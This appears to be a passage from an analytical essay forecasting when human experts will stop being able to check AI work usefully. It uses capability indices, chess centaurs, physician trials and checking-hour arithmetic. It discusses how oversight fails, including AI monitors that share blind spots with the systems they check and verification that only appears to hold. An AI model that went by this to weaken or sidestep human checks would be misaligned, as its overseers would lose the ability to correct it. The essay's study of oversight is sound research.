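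The top performer's level is the weakest of these inputs. It is based on only two people's test scores, and a later study by the same Lab, *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), classifies one of those people as a domain expert.

The later study also replaces the single scale with four. On scientific knowledge and reasoning, AI has probably passed every human group, so the first term is zero. On one chemistry test, the best model scored 81% and specialists with doctorates scored 43%. But every model since 2023 is above the human groups on this scale, which the study attributes to the tests rewarding broad recall. On long, practical tasks, the study projects that AI will pass committees of experts by mid-2027. On abstract puzzles, it projects that AI will match domain experts in spring 2027 and top performers in mid-2028. The 95% intervals for these projections are years wide.

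AI may also do worse at work than on tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared task lengths extrapolated from benchmark scores with the lengths of tasks AI completed inside two companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. An earlier METR chart showed the length of tasks AI can complete doubling every four months (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). At that rate, AI's performance at work is about 20 months behind that on tests.

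That conversion is rough, because some doublings are harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Naam also found that the gap between tests and work was growing. But progress could also be much faster. Cotra writes that if the recent acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

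### Adding the checking lag

Chess is the only domain with a long record of a checking lag, the time people remain useful as checkers after AI surpasses them. That lag lasted at least eight years from 2006. Centaurs (teams of a human and an engine) lost their advantage because engines kept improving, by only about 47 Elo points a year, so the lag should be shorter in domains where AI improves faster. Engels and colleagues likewise model success in their oversight games as depending on the gap in ability, not on how long ago it opened.

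The other way to estimate the lag is to assume it scales with the time AI takes to go from expert level to the best human level. Chess programs took about 11 years to do this, and the lag was about 0.7 times as long. General-purpose models reached the level of domain experts in May 2025 and, at the 14-point pace, would pass top performers 25 months later, in June 2027. The same ratio gives a lag of about 18 months.

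In the trials with written medical cases, doctors added nothing measurable to the AI's answers, so the low case has no lag.

| Input | Low case | Middle case | High case | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's level | 174 | 174 | 174 | Measured |
| Top performer's level | 182 | 182 | 182 | Extrapolated from two people's scores |
| Points gained a year | 28 | 14 | 14 | Measured, assumed to continue |
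| Delay between tests and work | None | None | 20 months | Assumed in low and middle cases, extrapolated in high case |
| Time until AI passes the best | 3 to 4 months | 7 months | 27 months | Extrapolated |
| Checking lag | None | 18 months | 8 years | Assumed, using chess and medicine |
| Total from November 2026 | 3 to 4 months | About 2 years | About 10 years | Sum of the two rows above |

Most of the difference between the low and high cases comes from the lag. Measuring the lag experimentally in more domains would therefore improve the estimate more than better forecasts of AI progress would.

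Published forecasts of when human review will stop helping are vague. According to *Nothing to Check*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2026 that software was "already in our centaur phase" and that the phase "may be very brief". *Software's Centaur Era* (2026) says the centaur era in chess lasted for decades and is now over, while Coey (2026) dates it from 2005 to about 2014. Writers disagree this much about how long people helped in chess, even though thousands of games were recorded, so forecasts for other work should have wide margins of error.

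### How many specialists are still ahead

During the crossing, the number of people better than the AI falls slowly at first and then very fast. Suppose a domain has 10,000 specialists. The table shows how many are better than an AI at different skill levels, first if the specialists' skill follows a bell curve and then if it follows a log-normal curve, which has a heavier upper tail. The log-normal figures use the 48% spread that Hunter and colleagues estimated for output in complex jobs.

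| AI's level | Better than the AI, bell curve | Better than the AI, log-normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists' mean | 5,000 | 4,100 |
| 1 standard deviation above | 1,590 | 1,380 |
| 2 standard deviations above | 230 | 440 |
| 3 standard deviations above | 13 | 140 |
| 4 standard deviations above | Probably none | 50 |

On the heavier-tailed log-normal curve, fewer people are ahead of the AI system at the start, because a few outstanding specialists pull the mean above the typical level. But more of them stay ahead for longer. The best of the 10,000 is about 8 standard deviations above the mean, compared with about 3.7 on the bell curve, so an AI system improving at a steady rate would take roughly twice as long to pass everyone. The bell curve may still be the better guide to checking, since the heaviest tails appear in career totals and not in how well people do a single piece of work.

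These figures also allow a guess at how many specialists still outperform the best model. Suppose the top performer is the best of 10,000 domain experts and skill follows a bell curve on Epoch AI's index. The 37 points between the typical expert and the top performer then equal 3.7 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is 10 points. In December 2025 the best model scored 155, one standard deviation above the typical expert, so about 1,590 of the 10,000 were still better. By November 2026 the best model was 2.9 standard deviations above, and about 19 were better. An institution that chose its checkers from the top sixth of the profession in late 2025 would by then have almost none who could outperform the best model.

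That number is for test questions, and it is probably higher at work. Some people the AI has surpassed can also still help check its output during the lag.

Training and retention change the numbers much less than AI progress does. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) describes an organisation's future checking capacity as the current capacity it retains plus what new practice and training add. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that long use of AI erodes the skills needed for oversight, so some current capacity will be lost. Suppose 230 specialists are ahead of the AI, a tenth of them lose the skills that keep them ahead in a year, and training adds ten. The total falls to 217. If the AI also gains one standard deviation that year, the total falls to about 13.

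### Hours of checking

The time needed to check a batch of AI work is

hours needed = items × share checked × hours per item

OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts in October 2026. If a specialist needs 40 hours to check each one, checking them all would take about 28,900 hours, or 16 years for one specialist working 1,800 hours a year. The 13 specialists who are better than an AI three standard deviations above the mean would need about 15 months, doing nothing else.

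About 45% of the manuscripts came with proofs that a computer can check. Suppose a person needs only two hours to confirm that the formal statement in such a proof matches the intended claim.

| How people check the 722 manuscripts | Hours | Working years |
|---|---|---|
| Read every manuscript | 28,900 | 16 |
| Read the 397 without a formal proof, and only the statements of the other 325 | 16,500 | 9 |
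| Read the 325 statements and a tenth of the other manuscripts | 2,250 | 1.3 |
| Read only statements, if all 722 had formal proofs | 1,440 | 0.8 |

The 40 hours and the two hours are assumptions, and both could be far too low for an important result. Five leading specialists took about a month to assess the Yang–Mills proof, even though a computer had already checked its logic.

Sampling saves the most time in practice. It can help an institution decide how far to trust the batch, but it leaves any errors in the unread manuscripts uncorrected. If 5% of the 397 manuscripts without formal proofs contain a serious error, about 20 are bad. A specialist who reads a random tenth will probably find about two of them and leave 18, and has roughly a one in eight chance of finding none.

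More accurate AI doesn't necessarily make oversight easier. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of a review agency that receives three times as many applications because of AI and will approve 1.5 times as many harmful ones as before, even if better screening halves its error rate. The paper adds that human inspectors are especially likely to miss rare targets, so checking very accurate output can cost more than checking mediocre output. It also cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon, who found that employers have to pay supervisors more to keep them vigilant as AI becomes more accurate.

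The amount of work to check is growing quickly too. New AI computing capacity has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Bogaart and colleagues. If AI output grew at the same rate, a team that can check everything today could check 40% in a year and 16% in two years, when the middle case ends. In many institutions, a shortage of hours will probably limit oversight before a lack of skill does. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that computing power can expand AI labour indefinitely but oversight depends on people, so the share of work they can verify tends towards zero.

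Stewart's upper estimate in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) is that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist, assuming they run on cheap models. If humans spent one minute a day checking each agent, the work would take about four million people full time.

### Four types of domain

The same calculation gives very different results depending on how widely human ability varies and how people find out whether the work was right.

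| Type of domain | Time until AI passes the best people | Checking lag after that | Who can check | Checking hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide range, mechanical checking (mathematics) | None left on many open problems | No obvious end for formal proofs, much shorter for others | People who can tell whether a formal statement means what it should | About 2 per formal proof, 40 or more per ordinary one |
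| Wide range, slow or disputed feedback (research strategy) | Perhaps 7 to 27 months | Probably short, and hard to measure | People who could have made a comparable plan | A full expert assessment of each plan |
| Moderate range, known outcomes (diagnosis) | None left against typical doctors on written cases, unknown against the best | None measured on written cases, probably longer with patients | Doctors whose past corrections improved results | Minutes per case, but very many cases |
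| Little expert advantage (website A/B tests) | None | None | Nobody yet identified | Better spent running the test |

The estimate for research strategy starts from evidence that people are still ahead. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of AI on work relevant to AI research. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. But the staff were judging by their own standards, and a good evaluation of an unfamiliar kind might not have impressed them. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) likewise writes that human scientists are still better at telling which questions are important and not merely tractable.

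Once AI passes the best research strategists, people will probably be able to oversee its research plans competently for only a short time. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), which is about university mathematics, argues that some tasks have no bounded check, meaning no limited set of steps that would show whether the work is right, so checking them takes the full competence needed to do them. A research plan is like this until its results come in, so people might not notice that their revisions have started making AI plans worse.

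Hospitals can find out sooner whether their physicians can oversee AI, and they may need to. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI system that the researchers made less and less reliable. When the AI was right 90% of the time, the physicians were right about 81% of the time, so they would have done better by copying it. When it was always wrong, they were right about 58% of the time.

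If the physicians would have corrected 58% of the AI's errors at every stage, they must have reversed about 16% of its right answers to score 81% in the first stage. By the formula for a competent overseer, their checking would then improve the results only if the AI was wrong more than about 22% of the time. The experienced radiologists who saw deliberately wrong mammogram categories had a similar threshold of 28%. Both thresholds came from artificial tasks, and 38% of the physicians were still in training.

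When the researchers asked them directly, only 37.5% of the physicians said that the AI had got worse. Physicians who were asked to form their own view before seeing the AI's answer were right 52% of the time in the final stage, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. This counts against the idea that forming a view first makes doctors better at catching errors.

### When AI is better at some skills than others

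One objection to the estimate is that AI never surpasses people at every task at once. A model that is better than every radiologist at finding bleeds may be worse than most of them at noticing that a scan belongs to the wrong patient.

If people stay ahead of AI on some parts of a job, they can competently check those parts for longer, and their checking capacity can also increase. If a job has ten equally long parts and people are still ahead in one, a checker who looks only at that part can cover ten times as many cases. The calculation should therefore use AI's level on each part, not its level in the profession as a whole.

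It is hard to know which part that is. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that people can tell whether a person and an AI system do better together than either does alone only afterwards, by comparing their answers with known ones. That comparison doesn't tell a doctor whom to trust on the current case, and an update to the AI may change the result.

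The measurements of uneven skill are also uncertain. The four-axis study had scores for only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and test. In six of its ten runs, AI had probably passed average people on abstract puzzles. In the other four, it had not, but it was about to pass every human group on long, practical tasks. Because these differences in skill change from run to run, an institution can't plan its staffing around them.

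Automation also tends to leave people with the hardest parts of a job. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that when machines take over the routine work, people lose the practice they need for what remains. So people may lose their advantage in one part of a job sooner than AI's weakness there would suggest.

### Panels and teams

Another objection is that a group can be better than its best member. The experienced radiologists corrected 46% of the AI's wrong categories and reversed 18% of its right ones. Suppose three of them judged each case independently and overruled the AI only if at least two agreed on the correction. They would correct about 44% of its errors but reverse only about 9% of its right answers. Their checking would then help if the AI was wrong more than 16% of the time, compared with 28% for a single radiologist. With nine radiologists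 and a majority vote, the threshold would fall to about 3%.

That is a large improvement, but it depends on the radiologists making independent mistakes. The fifteen people who predicted website tests agreed so much that they were worth fewer than two independent judges. Radiologists who trained together and saw the same AI output would probably be less independent than the improvement assumes, but more independent than those fifteen people.

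Panels also use up experts' hours. In the opening example, the hospital's three best radiologists could check 15% of its scans if only one of them read each scan. If each scan needed nine readers that good, the hospital would have to recruit six more, and the panel could check at most 5% of the scans. Ferrario and colleagues argue that researchers should look for efficient gains, because a small improvement may not be worth a lot of monitoring and deliberation.

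AI has overtaken expert panels on some kinds of test but not on others. The score of the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's committee of experts converts to about 153 points on Epoch AI's index, which the best model reached in November 2025. That comparison covers only technical and scientific tests. In the four-axis study, committees of experts were still ahead of AI in August 2026 on abstract puzzles and long, practical tasks. None of these scores came from experts reviewing an AI system's answers.

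### AI assistants for human checkers

If people can use AI to check AI, their own ability may not have to keep up with that of the system they oversee. AI critics that point out flaws have helped weaker judges, and *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) cites a large 2025 study in which an AI system narrowed the options a person could choose from, and the two together did better than either alone. An assistant like this could lengthen the checking lag and reduce the hours needed to check each item.

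AI could also take over the checking. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) predicts that organisations short of checkers will build chains of AI systems that check one another, leaving people to review only uncertain or high-stakes decisions. In theory, that would solve the shortage of checking hours.

AI checkers may share the faults of the systems they check. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) warns that a model checking its own output can't detect errors that it makes consistently. Suppose an AI system makes 50 errors, and a copy of it has the same blind spot for 30 of them. If the copy catches 18 of the other 20 errors, then 32 remain. A company that had tested the copy only on errors outside the blind spot would have seen it catch 90% of them, and would expect only 5 to remain. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* describes the same danger, in which the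 share of work that seems to have been verified holds steady while the true quality of checking falls.

A good AI checker also gives an organisation less reason to maintain its own experts. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* points out that this becomes a problem if the checker becomes unavailable. It suggests that people could keep their skills through simulations or independent diagnosis instead of doing all the routine work, though this takes time the AI would have saved.

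An institution can test whether an assistant extends human checking or replaces it. One set of cases goes to the AI and the assistant alone, and a similar set goes to the same two systems with a person who makes the final decision. The institution then compares the errors that remain. If the person makes no difference, it should not count that person's hours as oversight capacity.
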